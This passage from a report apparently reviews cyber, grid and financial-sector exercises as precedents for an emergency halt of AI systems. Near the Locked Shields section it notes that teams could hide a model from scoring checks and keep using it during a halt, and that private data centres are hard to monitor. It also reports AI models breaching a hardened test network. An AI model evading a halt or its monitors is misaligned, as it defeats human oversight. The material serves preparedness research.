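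An emergency halt of AI systems could also change electricity demand suddenly. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup supplies almost at once, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The voltage rose too high and grid operators had to lower it, but there was no blackout. A halt that stopped many large AI data centres at once could remove considerably more demand. Unlike the players in GridEx VII, operators would be able to see this happening, but they would have less time to react. They would want a warning and a staggered shutdown, and whoever ordered the halt would have to decide whether the danger left time for either.

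A halt could also make another failure harder to repair. If SCADA broke down for some ordinary reason during the halt, the utility's engineers and its software supplier might have to fix it without the AI tools they now use to read logs and write code. The maps of outside connections that CI Fortify asks for would show some of this dependence, but probably not how much a supplier's own support desk relies on AI.

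## Cyber Storm, the United States government's national exercise

Cyber Storm puts organisations from many sectors into the same invented crisis, whereas GridEx involves one sector and its government partners. According to CISA's history of the exercise, Congress mandated the series, and the Department of Homeland Security ran the first edition in February 2006 with more than 115 organisations. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 called for a National Cyber Exercise. Cyber Storm VIII, held in March 2022, was the first edition with that title, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022).

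The players take part from their normal workplaces, some of which are abroad. In 2024 they came from more than 100 companies in 12 infrastructure sectors, 35 federal departments and agencies, and 11 partner countries. Thirteen states also played or observed.

### How the scenarios changed

| Edition | Date | Main sectors or subject | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | February 2006 | IT, communications, energy, air transport | More than 115 organisations |
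| II | March 2008 | Chemicals, IT, communications, rail and pipelines | More than 40 companies, 9 states |
| III | September 2010 | The new national response plan | 60 companies, 11 states |
| IV | Between 2010 and 2016 | 15 smaller exercises for states, federal agencies and foreign partners | More than 1,250 participants |
| V | March 2016 | Health care and retail | More than 1,200 players |
| VI | Spring 2018 | Manufacturing and transport | |
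| VII | August 2020 | Weaknesses in the core of the internet | About 2,000 participants |
| VIII | March 2022 | Ransomware in offices and industrial plants | More than 2,000 participants |
| IX | April 2024 | Cloud services, mainly in food and agriculture | More than 2,200 participants |

In the early editions, planners simulated attacks on a few sectors. Since 2020 they have tended to simulate attacks on technology that nearly every sector uses, which is closer to what an AI halt would do. The number of participants has hardly changed since the seventh edition, for which CISA (2020) counted about 2,000.

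### The national response plan

Cyber Storm III was the main test of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP), which sets out who does what in a serious cyberattack and was still a draft during the exercise. The government presented a first version in 2009 and finalised the plan only after President Obama ordered a review in July 2016, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Releases Final National Cyber Incident Response Plan*.

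Under the plan, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attackers, CISA leads technical help to the victims, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, and the affected organisation manages its own recovery. In a "significant" incident, the Cyber Response Group, a committee under the National Security Council, can recommend setting up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to coordinate the agencies' operations. The coordination group does not give any agency new legal powers. It could help carry out an AI halt, but somebody else would need the authority to order one.

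Officials rate incidents on a six-level scale, which Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes roughly as follows.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on, for example, national security, public safety or the economy |
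| 4 | Red | Likely to have significant consequences |
| 5 | Black | An imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives |

The line between "measurable" and "significant" is hard to draw. In Cyber Storm IX, CISA and other agencies rated the invented attack orange, but the Cyber Response Group commented that an incident of that size should realistically be red. Both colours count as significant, so the group still recommended a coordination group. The planners had fixed the facts of this attack in advance. In a real attack, officials would have less information and would probably disagree more.

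The scale would be hard to use for an AI halt. Level 5 covers imminent threats, so it could in principle apply to a dangerous AI system that had not yet harmed anyone, but officials would first have to agree that the system's behaviour was a cyber incident. They would also have no obvious way to rate the damage from their own order to switch the system off.

The plan is out of date. It predates CISA, which now has a leading role under it, and Congress has told the agency to revise it every two years. CISA (2023) expected to publish a new version by the end of 2024. In December 2024 it released only a draft for public comment, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), with a notice that the text was not the government's final position. Comments closed on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. Matthews still described the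 update as a draft after the technology outages of November 2026, so the 2016 plan apparently remains in force.

### Cyber Storm VIII

In the 2022 scenario, an attacker used a previously unknown software flaw to break into office networks and the industrial systems that run factories, water supplies and railways. Some victims found that the ransomware had encrypted their backups too. CISA reported five findings:

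1. **National plans need updating.** Companies made little use of them during the attack. States had built their own plans around the NCIRP, but it didn't tell them in enough detail what federal help they could expect.
2. **Government and industry still struggle to share information.** Many players did not know how far the attack had spread, and followed simulated social media to find out.
3. **Organisations should review their incident plans and train staff to use them.** Some ransomware plans did not cover newer tactics, such as attackers contacting the victim's customers.
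4. **Organisations need a joint response for office and industrial networks.** Many handled the two separately because their written procedures did.
5. **Public communication is part of the response.** Companies that had prepared messages and chosen spokespeople were better able to answer complaints and rumours.

Companies said there were too many national documents to be much use during an attack. For the same reason, staff probably won't look at a national plan for an AI halt during an emergency unless their companies have copied the relevant steps into their own procedures and contracts.

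The players also relied on the media, and some said their senior leaders took the attack more seriously once simulated news reports showed that other organisations had the same problem. In a real halt, many executives might hear about the order from the news before any official reached them, and they would have to decide whether to believe it.

The exercise also showed some progress. For the first time in the series, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group formed in response to events in play, and its members then held daily calls. Also for the first time, agencies from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand wrote a joint technical warning during the exercise. Intelligence agencies ran a parallel classified exercise and passed unclassified extracts to the other players, although players found declassification too slow. Declassification could be even slower in an AI halt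 if the evidence of danger came from secret sources, and a company might be reluctant to shut down a profitable system without seeing that evidence.

### Cyber Storm IX

In the 2024 exercise, the attack slowed deliveries from food plants to shops and disrupted payments at grocers, according to HSToday. CISA reported eight findings:

1. **Cloud security depends on both the provider and the customer.** Many customers did not know which tasks were theirs.
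2. **Organisations still depend too much on individual people.** A new recruit on the help desk or an absent executive could hold up the response. Technical staff also had trouble knowing when to bring in lawyers, press officers and business leaders.
3. **Companies would report attacks sooner if the government shared more information, faster.** Players who reported an incident heard nothing back, and officials spent a long time deciding how to label information that was already public.
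4. **Organisations want a simpler way to report.** If attackers hit a state's tax, health and transport agencies, the state might have to report to a different federal department for each.
5. **Many participants do not understand how federal agencies coordinate.** They were unsure what the government would do with their reports or what help would follow.
6. **Countries need better ways to share information.** They told each other that attacks were happening but held back technical details, and it was unclear who at CISA should speak to foreign partners.
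7. **Existing information-sharing networks need closer links.** These include the ISACs and the "fusion centers", where state and local police exchange information with federal agencies.
8. **Established relationships speed up a response.** State officials preferred to deal with people they already knew at CISA's regional offices.

Participants had a stake in some of these conclusions. Companies want fewer reports to file, and CISA's own report recorded their view that CISA was the logical agency to receive them. A single reporting channel may still be a good idea, but other agencies might have presented the case differently. The exercise also left out reporting duties under a 2022 law that had not yet taken effect, so it is better evidence about voluntary reporting than about what companies will do when the law requires them to report.

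### Shared responsibility in the cloud

When a company rents computing from a cloud provider, the provider protects the buildings, machines and underlying software, while the company protects what it puts on them, including its data, staff accounts and settings. The company's share of the work depends on the service. A company that rents virtual machines usually has to keep their software up to date itself, whereas one that uses a finished web application mostly has to control who can log in. Either party may manage the encryption keys, depending on what the company has bought.

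In Cyber Storm IX, many customers were surprised by how little their cloud providers could see. Providers deliberately limit their own view of what customers are doing. If an attacker steals an administrator's password at a food distributor and deletes its database of orders, the provider may see only an administrator deleting a database. The distributor is responsible for noticing the attack, but its staff may be waiting for the provider to warn them.

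Other arrangements add to the confusion. Some providers had drawn criticism for including basic security logs only in their more expensive packages, so a customer could be responsible for detecting an attack without having the records to do it. Many organisations buy cloud services through a reseller and have no direct contact at the provider. Most participants had not looked closely at their service agreements before the exercise, which set out how much help the provider must give and how quickly.

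Providers' staff sat in the simulation cell, so controllers did not have to guess at their answers. The staff received far fewer questions than the organisers had expected. Some organisations had not discovered the cloud attack by the end of play, and others may have been able to deal with it themselves, so the low number of questions doesn't prove that customers would forget to call their providers. But customers who have not read their agreements would find it hard to ask for the right help.

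In an AI halt, whoever can stop a system may not know what it is used for. If a hospital sends questions to a model that its developer runs, the developer can cut off access centrally. If the hospital runs its own copy of a model on rented machines, the cloud provider can switch off the machines but may not know whether they are summarising old records or helping to schedule surgery. The order would also have to reach the hospital, which does know, preferably before the provider acted.

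### Cyber Storm X

CISA scheduled the tenth exercise for autumn 2026, and HSToday reported that 2,000 infrastructure owners and operators were expected to attend. As of early December 2026, there was no confirmation that it had taken place. The announcement mentioned AI risks in passing but gave no scenario, so it does not show that players faced an AI problem or used AI tools. CISA has rehearsed AI incidents separately, in tabletop exercises.

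The effect of CISA's staff cuts on the exercise is also unknown. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026), published on 26 October 2026, described the agency as "still recovering from major workforce cuts". The eighth Cyber Storm took about 15 months from first planning to final evaluation, and its five main planning meetings each drew between 100 and 330 people. A smaller agency might well struggle to repeat that, but there is no evidence yet that the cuts delayed or shrank Cyber Storm X.

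### What breadth adds and what it costs

Because Cyber Storm involves many sectors, it can test whether the federal government copes when they all need help at once. In the 2024 exercise, some important agencies lacked the resources to help rate the attack. The exercise also showed that most of the federal agencies responsible for particular sectors lacked the knowledge and resources to coordinate a technical response. GridEx could have exposed this weakness only in the agencies that deal with electricity.

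A broad exercise also exposes conflicts between real emergencies and simulated ones. During Cyber Storm VIII, another federal coordination group was handling real events. The exercise didn't test how the two groups would work together, but it made the organisers aware that they might have to. An AI halt could easily coincide with a cyberattack, particularly if attackers saw the halt as a good time to strike.

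Cyber Storm covers many sectors but includes few organisations from each. By comparison, more than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII, nearly all of them concerned with electricity. In Cyber Storm IX, 30 private organisations came from food and agriculture, and roughly 70 companies came from the other 11 sectors, an average of six or seven each. With so few volunteers, the exercise can reveal a problem in banking or water supply but not how common it is.

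Each participant also gets fewer prepared injects. Exercise staff released about 2,650 in Cyber Storm VIII, an average of about 17 for each company, federal agency, state and partner country, or fewer than six a day. Some organisations surely received many more, and staff improvised others during play. Even so, this is a small number for testing something as complicated as a hospital network or a port.

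The two exercises also produced little evidence about how a failure in one sector damages another. Organisations mostly dealt with their own version of a common attack, and the findings are largely about communication. They give little idea of how long a supermarket could keep trading without its payment processor. A government would want to know such things before it halted AI systems that both businesses might use.

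The exercises also ran short of time, because organisations usually try to solve a problem internally before they ask for outside help, which delays national coordination. In 2022, the leaders of the ISACs' joint council ran out of time to test how they would work with federal officials. In 2024, play ended before the coordination group could show what it would do. A three-day exercise about an AI halt would probably also end before anyone had to decide when to switch the systems back on, unless the scenario skipped ahead, as GridEx VII's did to one month after the attack.

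## Locked Shields, the live-fire exercise run from Estonia

In Locked Shields, attackers break into working computers while the players try to keep them running, whereas the damage in GridEx and Cyber Storm exists only in the script. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn runs the exercise. The centre opened in 2008, a year after cyberattacks disrupted Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries. NATO accredits the centre, but member countries fund and staff it, and its publications do not represent NATO policy.

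The exercise first ran in 2010, as Baltic Cyber Shield. That edition had 60 participants from four nations, according to *Locked Shields 2026* (Kovacs, 2026). The organisers adopted the present name in 2012, according to *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (Ottis, 2024). *Locked Shields 2013* (Kasak, 2013) reports that ten teams of about ten people each defended the networks that year. In 2026 more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, but in only 16 teams, because countries now combine their experts. Some teams have more than 200 members.

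### Two days of attacks on Berylia

Each team plays a rapid-reaction force sent to help Berylia, a fictional island state in the North Atlantic. Its neighbour, Crimsonia, is attacking its infrastructure. All teams start with identical copies of Berylia's networks, so their results are much easier to compare than those of utilities in GridEx.

The networks run on a cyber range, a closed set of computers built for practice, which participants reach through an encrypted connection. Most of the machines are simulated in software, but some components of the power, water, air-defence and satellite systems are physical devices. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) reports that in 2018 each team looked after 140 machines offering 1,425 services.

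The organisers name the teams by colour:

- The **Blue Teams** defend the networks, usually from their home countries. They may not attack anyone.
- The **Red Team** attacks from Tallinn, following a campaign plan with timed objectives.
- The **Green Team** builds the range and keeps it working.
- The **White Team** is exercise control. It sends injects and keeps score, and some of its members play ordinary users of Berylia's services.
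- The **Yellow Team** assesses the defenders' reports and compiles an overall picture of events.

An edition unfolds roughly as follows:

1. **Trial run.** On 25 and 26 March 2026, 16 teams from universities, industry and the defence community played a preliminary version, according to the University of Tartu (2026).
2. **Familiarisation.** Teams explore the networks, look for weaknesses and prepare repairs. In 2026 training and familiarisation lasted from 13 to 21 April, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026).
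3. **Attack days.** The Red Team attacks for two days, in two phases a day. It usually starts by stealing or altering data and leaves attempts to knock services offline until the end.
4. **Review.** The teams discuss the exercise in a hotwash and later receive an after-action report.

During the attacks, other members of each Blue Team work on separate tracks. Forensic specialists search files for traces of the intruders and submit answers that a computer marks. Lawyers analyse how the law applies to each incident, and press officers deal with social media and sometimes give live interviews. Another track covers national-level decisions. Every team must send situation reports, so its technicians keep explaining what has happened while they are still trying to stop it.

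### How the scoring trades availability against security

The rules of Locked Shields forbid teams from unplugging a computer, the surest way to protect it from a remote attacker, because teams must provide services while defending their systems. The scoring also discourages it. According to *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022), a team in 2022 could gain or lose as many points for the uptime of its services as for its defence against attacks. Even so, the paper found that when services went down, the usual cause was the defenders' own excessive precautions.

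Until 2021 the organisers gave a service worth *W* points a score of *W* to the power of *U*, where *U* was the share of the time it was available. The example below applies this formula to a service worth 1,000 points over 16 hours of scored play.

| Time offline | Uptime | Points kept | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 931 | 69 |
| 48 minutes | 95% | 708 | 292 |
| 96 minutes | 90% | 501 | 499 |
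| 8 hours | 50% | 32 | 968 |

Suppose a team finds a flaw that the attackers are certain to use, and it would lose 400 points (an invented figure) if the attack succeeded. If the repair takes the service offline for 48 minutes, the team should make it, because it would lose 292 points instead of 400. The break-even point is about 71 minutes, so if the repair takes 96 minutes, the team does better to leave the service running and accept the attack. If the attackers had only an even chance of using the flaw, the break-even point would fall to about 31 minutes.

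A bank deciding whether to take its website down for a repair faces the same choice, but nobody tells it in advance what each outcome will cost.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the formula with an S-shaped curve. The idea is that users hardly mind a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and in the end don't care whether a service works 5 or 10 percent of the time. Mäses and colleagues acknowledge that research is still needed to show whether real users feel this way.

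Some teams have tried to deceive the scoring system by setting up dummy services that answered the automatic checks but did nothing useful, or by replacing a working website with a static copy. The organisers responded by disguising the checks and changing the addresses they came from every five to ten minutes. They also wrote a program that behaves like a customer in an online shop, logging in, buying something and confirming that the order went through.

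### The 2025 and 2026 editions

In 2025 the organisers added cloud-based infrastructure, injects about quantum computing, and "AI-driven narratives", according to the CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). They also redesigned the scoring to reward collaboration and resilience, though the announcement did not explain how. In early editions, teams could earn extra points for helping each other, but the organisers struggled to measure this help and reconcile it with the competition between teams, according to Max Smeets and Brita Achberger's *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

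The Red Team carried out about 8,000 attacks over two days in April 2026. The main new element was an election system, according to the CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Elections are a useful addition because, even after the service is restored, voters have to believe the count.

A joint team from Latvia and Singapore won Locked Shields 2026, ahead of one from Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland, according to LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026). LMT is a Latvian telecoms company with employees on the winning team. Nordic Defence Sector (2026) reported that Sweden and France came third.

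### AI in attack and defence

Shortly after the 2026 exercise, a CCDCOE representative told the defence publication Janes that large language models had become a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*. The centre's director, Tõnis Saar, said that AI was changing both sides and that this made it more important to turn the exercise's lessons into training. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, used the exercise to test AI tools, according to its article *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026). None of these statements included a measurement of how much AI had helped.

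Evidence about attackers has since become stronger. Two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network without human help, although the UK AI Security Institute had built it without a deliberate way in (Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Nobody was actively defending that network, so the result does not show how the models would do against a Blue Team of 200 people, and Locked Shields would be a good place to test this.

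The CCDCOE took a step in that direction in November 2026, when it brought AI agents into Crossed Swords, its smaller exercise for training attackers, according to *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed the agents with OpenAI's help.

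If defenders come to rely on AI in the same way, an emergency halt would weaken them, while criminals and hostile states might ignore the order.

### How much a high score reveals

Because the attacks are real, observers can see whether a team keeps intruders out, which no tabletop exercise can show. *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a master's thesis, has the most detailed public figures. It combines interviews with four teams and the official scores from 2024.

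| Team | Members | Main aim | Points lost to attacks | Availability points | Legal points | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 118 | Teaching newcomers | 6,361 | 16,368 | 9,511 | 54,003 |
| H | 240 | Giving many people the experience | 9,610 | 14,908 | 14,505 | 55,069 |
| J | 285 | Winning | 4,291 | 15,634 | 12,158 | 62,527 |
| P | 205 | Winning | 4,658 | 16,463 | 14,478 | 63,053 |
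| Average of all 18 teams | | | 8,938 | 15,420 | 12,226 | 54,246 |

Team P won the exercise. Team H finished ahead of Team F even though it lost far more points to attacks and kept its services running less of the time. Its lawyers made up the difference by earning almost 5,000 more points than Team F's. Judging which team is better at protecting a power grid therefore requires the category scores as well as the total.

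Teams J and P both held full-team rehearsals. Team J discovered in rehearsal that some of the previous year's scripts no longer worked, and had time to repair them. But because of a misunderstanding during the exercise, nobody ran another script that should have blocked an early wave of attacks. Tammsoo recommends rehearsals and clear rules for passing difficult problems to senior staff. Both are sensible, but four teams are too few to show how much either helped, especially as the two that rehearsed most were also the two that aimed mainly to win. The interviews also took place about nine months after the exercise, when memories may have faded.

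Some tactics that suit the exercise would be poor ones elsewhere. Team F assumed that the Red Team knew every flaw in its web applications, so it saw little point in repairing 19 flaws out of 20. It isolated the applications instead, which kept the websites up but left them open to defacement. In real life, repairing 19 flaws would stop many attackers who did not know about the last one. Similarly, Team P noticed that the judges in the reporting track wanted something different from the reports its members wrote at work.

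The defenders also have only days to learn a network they did not build. A utility's own engineers would know why an old server was still running and what would break without it. The exercise is more realistic for the outside specialists a company might call in after an attack. Even so, the users are exercise staff who lose no wages and miss no medical appointments when a service fails, so nobody has to explain an outage to an angry customer.

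The placings seem to reflect some lasting skill, not just luck. Germany and Singapore won together in 2025, then came second and first respectively in separate teams in 2026. If placings were random, two particular teams out of 16 would have a 1 in 120 chance of taking the top two places. This is one pattern picked out afterwards, so it is suggestive at best, and the skill could be as much in playing the game as in defending real networks.

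There is less evidence about what participants learn. Maennel (2017), in *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises*, found that claims about learning were often anecdotal. She also noted that organisers could not easily check whether people worked differently afterwards, because much of that work is confidential. In a survey after the 2022 exercise, 93 percent of respondents said they would recommend Locked Shields to colleagues, but only about 10 percent of the defenders replied, and a recommendation does not show that someone learned from the exercise.

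Opinions differ on whether cyber exercises should have winners. Cyber Europe, which the European Union's cybersecurity agency organises, keeps no score, according to *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019). Pihelgas, who built the availability scoring for Locked Shields, argues that competition motivates people. Participants seem to want competition too. When the Locked Shields organisers held back the overall ranking in 2021, most teams posted their totals in the general chat, so anyone could rank those teams.

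The CCDCOE defends the format mainly by arguing that the contest serves cooperation. Spain's defence staff (EMAD) took a similar view after its team came 12th in 2026. Its *Spain achieves its strategic objectives in the 'Locked Shields 2026' exercise* (2026) counts the exercise as a success because civilian and military experts met and built a network. Such contacts could well matter in a crisis, as the Cyber Storm findings also suggest, but a team can claim them whatever its score.

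Smeets and Achberger's objection to the format is harder to answer. Real cyber campaigns can last for years and seldom have a clear winner, so a contest that ends after a few days may mislead officials about what they are preparing for.

### Timing the shutdown of AI systems

Organisers could use a live-fire range to measure how long teams take to shut down AI services and what else stops working when they do. They could install language models on Berylia's networks, for example to sort emergency calls or help the defenders read their logs. Partway through an attack day, exercise control would order the teams to stop the models, then lift the order some hours later. Maennel has proposed using five timestamps to measure how teams handle attacks, and organisers might be able to extract some of these from recorded network traffic. They could use a similar method to record when each model gave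 its last answer, when the call centre went back to sorting calls by hand, and when everything worked normally again.

The organisers would first have to change the scoring. Under the present rules, a team that obeyed a halt order at once would lose points for every minute its AI services were down. After the order, the organisers would need to award points for stopping the models and still deduct points if the emergency line failed.

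The temptation to cheat would also reverse, because a team might block the scoring checks from reaching a model and quietly keep using it. The Green Team could catch this because it runs the underlying machines and can see their load. In a real halt, a government would not usually be able to monitor a private data centre this way.

A range could also help estimate how much a halt weakens cyber defence. Since every team has the same network, half the teams could lose their AI tools on the first day and the other half on the second. Comparing each team's results with and without AI would be more reliable than comparing different teams, because the points lost to attacks already differed by more than 5,000 among the four teams in the table. With 16 teams, the estimate would still be rough.

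The results would depend heavily on how the range was built. If no one had connected the hospital's appointment system to a language model, switching off the model would not affect appointments, though it might in a real hospital. Stopping a few models on a range may also take much less time than stopping a service spread across several data centres. More than 100 industry partners, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, contributed to the 2026 edition. If such companies supplied their actual shutdown procedures, the timings would be more realistic.

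## Financial-sector exercises on closing and reopening markets

Finance is probably the closest precedent for an emergency AI halt, because exchanges and regulators sometimes stop a working system on purpose. In the United States, a stock exchange can halt trading under its own rules. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can also suspend all share trading for up to 90 days unless the president objects. The market must then reopen without anyone trading on faulty records. Banks and regulators have rehearsed parts of this process since at least 2011.

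### Clearing, settlement and reconciliation

After a buyer and seller agree on a price, the trade still has to go through clearing, settlement and reconciliation. **Clearing** is working out what each side owes. A clearing house usually does this, and also stands between the two sides in case one of them fails to pay. **Settlement** is the exchange of the shares for the money, which in the United States normally happens one business day after the trade. **Reconciliation** is checking that everyone's records of the same trades agree.

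Suppose a broker buys 1,000 shares at $50 in the morning and sells 700 of them at $51 in the afternoon. The clearing house combines the two trades, so the next day the broker receives 300 shares and pays $14,300. If a cyberattack deletes the afternoon sale from the clearing house's records, the clearing house expects the broker to take all 1,000 shares and pay $50,000. If trading then resumes and the price drops by $5, the broker's holding has lost $1,500, but the clearing house calculates a loss of $5,000 and may demand extra cash to cover it. With thousands of brokers in the same position, some could run out of cash because of losses that never happened. The clearing house and brokers therefore have to reconcile their records before the market reopens.

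### Quantum Dawn

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade body for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers, has run the Quantum Dawn exercises about every two years since 2011. The second exercise, on 18 July 2013, dealt most directly with closing a market. More than 500 people from about 50 organisations took part, according to a statement carried by Mondo Visione, and the six-hour exercise simulated several trading days.

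The attackers in the scenario used stolen administrator accounts to set off an automatic sell-off in certain shares, then issued false press releases to make the fall in prices look justified. Counterfeit telecoms equipment slowed the investigators. Later attacks corrupted the code of a widely used trading application and disrupted the processing of completed trades. According to SIFMA's *Quantum Dawn 2* (2013), the planners intended all this to force a decision to close the market by the end of the exercise, and the industry's Market Response Committee did close it.

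The result is evidence that the committee could assemble and agree, but only weak evidence that it would choose the right moment to close markets in a real attack, because the scripted attack worsened until closing was the obvious answer. SIFMA did not publish how long the decision took or describe a reopening. It recommended formal procedures for deciding when to open and close, and better guidelines for judging whether an incident threatens the whole system, so the committee probably relied heavily on its members' judgement.

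In the 2015 edition, by contrast, attacks on exchanges disrupted share trading without forcing a closure, and then the overnight settlement process failed at a clearing house. More than 650 people from over 80 institutions took part, according to SIFMA (2015). In the 2023 edition, a fictional cloud-hosted supplier that much of the industry used to trade US government bonds went offline. SIFMA reported that 98 percent of firms polled during that exercise said they had plans for losing a critical supplier. Only 80 percent said those plans could cover an outage of 24 hours or more, and an AI halt could easily last longer than a day.

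About 1,000 people from more than 100 financial institutions and various public bodies took part in the latest edition, Quantum Dawn VIII, from 4 to 6 November 2025. It combined a tabletop exercise with discussions inside each firm and panels of experts. In the scenario, a hurricane flooded data centres in New Jersey, and someone cut a transatlantic cable. Ransomware then hit ACME Clearing, a fictional clearing house, which disconnected itself to avoid infecting others. The Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which handles clearing and settlement for most American share trades, cut its links to ACME.

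Nearly two-thirds of participants were highly confident that their organisation could respond to several crises at once, according to SIFMA (2026). They found the cable cut hardest, partly because many firms had not fully mapped what depended on the cable. Only 35 percent reported that their essential staff had credentials to enter restricted areas during an emergency, and the scheme that issued many of these passes was closing. SIFMA also concluded that firms should practise disconnecting from a damaged supplier and reconnecting afterwards.

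The 35 percent figure is more informative than the confidence rating, because a firm can check whether it has issued passes, while participants may have felt confident only because the discussion went smoothly. Players only talked through the disconnection, so the exercise could not show how long reconnecting real systems would take.

### Waking Shark and SIMEX

The British exercise Waking Shark II took place in London on 12 November 2013. About 220 people from 14 firms, six market infrastructure operators, and several public authorities attended. They had four hours to work through three simulated days of attacks by a hostile state.

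The main finding was that no single body coordinated the industry's communications. Several groups already linked banks, but none could reach the many institutions outside the core of large firms. Keeling suggested in *Waking Shark II Desktop Cyber Exercise Report to participants* that one industry body, possibly the British Bankers' Association, should coordinate them. Some firms also wanted the authorities to take more of a lead. Britain had just split its financial regulator in two, and some firms that answered to both new regulators did not know they had to report an attack to both.

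Nobody reported the attack to the police. No police officers were in the room, and some players may have assumed that posting on the industry's information-sharing platform was enough. Participants said that the size of the audience, and possibly the presence of the authorities, discouraged open discussion. Organisers of an AI halt exercise would have the same problem if they put AI companies in a large room with their regulators, and might get franker answers from smaller groups.

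A later series, SIMEX, involves more firms, which take part from their own offices. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership of the Bank of England, other authorities and the industry, develops the exercises. On 9 November 2018, 29 of the most important firms and infrastructure operators responded to a simulated cyberattack and discussed it on conference calls. Afterwards, they submitted written answers on how they would cope if a major international bank could not operate for a long time.

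The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) reports that firms differed widely in their willingness to suspend services when they could not be sure that their systems held correct data. This is the exercise's most relevant finding for an AI halt. The differences matter because a bank that keeps sending payments after another has stopped may pay out money without receiving what the other owes it. The Bank of England promised guidelines on controlled suspensions. The exercise also showed that banks store their data too differently for one to take over easily from another.

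SIMEX 24, held on 2 October 2024, went further by simulating an infrastructure failure that required "a total shut down and restart of the sector". That makes it a closer rehearsal of an AI halt than any edition of GridEx or Cyber Storm. The Bank of England's announcement, *SIMEX 24* (2024), contained no findings, so it is unclear whether firms agreed on the order in which to restart. An earlier edition took place in 2022, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024).

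In October 2026, the financial industry simulated the loss of a cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). This was apparently SIMEX26, which has the same scenario as a longer stress test that the Bank of England launched in April. Firms in the longer test examine how the disruption could threaten financial stability. The Bank plans to publish findings in summer 2027, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

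The British programme now covers AI too. The authorities scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents involving the most advanced AI models, and the Bank will include such models in its 2027 stress test. In these scenarios, AI is mainly a source of attacks and disruption. The trade body UK Finance has pointed to the precautionary shutdown of a service that many firms share, which is closer to a halt. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank has also been looking at "kill switches" for AI trading systems. Such a switch would stop particular trading systems, while a general halt could also disable the tools banks use to detect fraud or answer customers.

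### The G7 exercises

A bank in London may clear trades in Paris and hold its dollars in New York, so closing a market in one country quickly affects others. The G7 planned its first cross-border exercise for June 2019, with 24 financial authorities taking part over three days, according to Insurance Journal (2019). In April 2024, 23 authorities and some private firms rehearsed their response to an attack on financial institutions in all seven countries, according to Finadium's *G7 conducts cross-border financial sector cyber attack scenario*. The most recent exercise, on 18 May 2026, simulated another attack across the G7. The group has adopted a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often, according to the Bank of Canada (2026).

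The public announcements describe who took part and why, but not what went wrong. The G7's guidance on reconnection is more useful to an outsider. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice* (2025) sets out how a firm that others have disconnected after a cyberattack can qualify for reconnection. The *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) adds practical detail. Both are voluntary and deal with one damaged firm at a time, so they cover only part of what reopening a whole market would require.

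### A closure and reopening, step by step

The invented case below combines the British and American arrangements with the G7 guidance. One afternoon, brokers notice that a clearing house's records do not match their own.

1. **Detection.** Staff at the clearing house try to establish whether they are dealing with a software fault or an attack, and which records are wrong. Misleading clues can cost hours here, and the attackers in Quantum Dawn 2 planted counterfeit telecoms equipment for that purpose.
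2. **The call.** Senior people from firms and authorities join a conference call, assuming that the lines work. In Britain they would belong to the Cross Market Business Continuity Group, which the Bank of England chairs. In Waking Shark II, some firms thought that this group should have met earlier, while others felt that it had little to do when it did meet except share information.
3. **The decision.** Exchanges can close, or firms can disconnect from the clearing house and leave the rest of the market open. Firms can also pause only some kinds of traffic. A complete disconnection is a serious step because it prevents further transactions, as A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* points out.
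4. **Public notice.** The authorities and the industry announce which markets have closed, when they will next give an update, and what happens to trades already made. In the 2018 SIMEX, firms agreed on public statements in under an hour, using a process that UK Finance coordinated. This was a clear improvement on earlier exercises.
5. **Frozen positions.** Investors cannot sell, but their debts still fall due. A fund that planned to sell shares to repay a loan on Thursday now needs to borrow, and a central bank may have to lend to the banks. Staff set aside trades that have not yet settled so that nobody processes them twice.
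6. **Data checks.** The clearing house restores its records from a copy it trusts and reconciles them with the brokers' records. A named senior person signs a statement that the systems are safe, ideally with support from an outside security firm.
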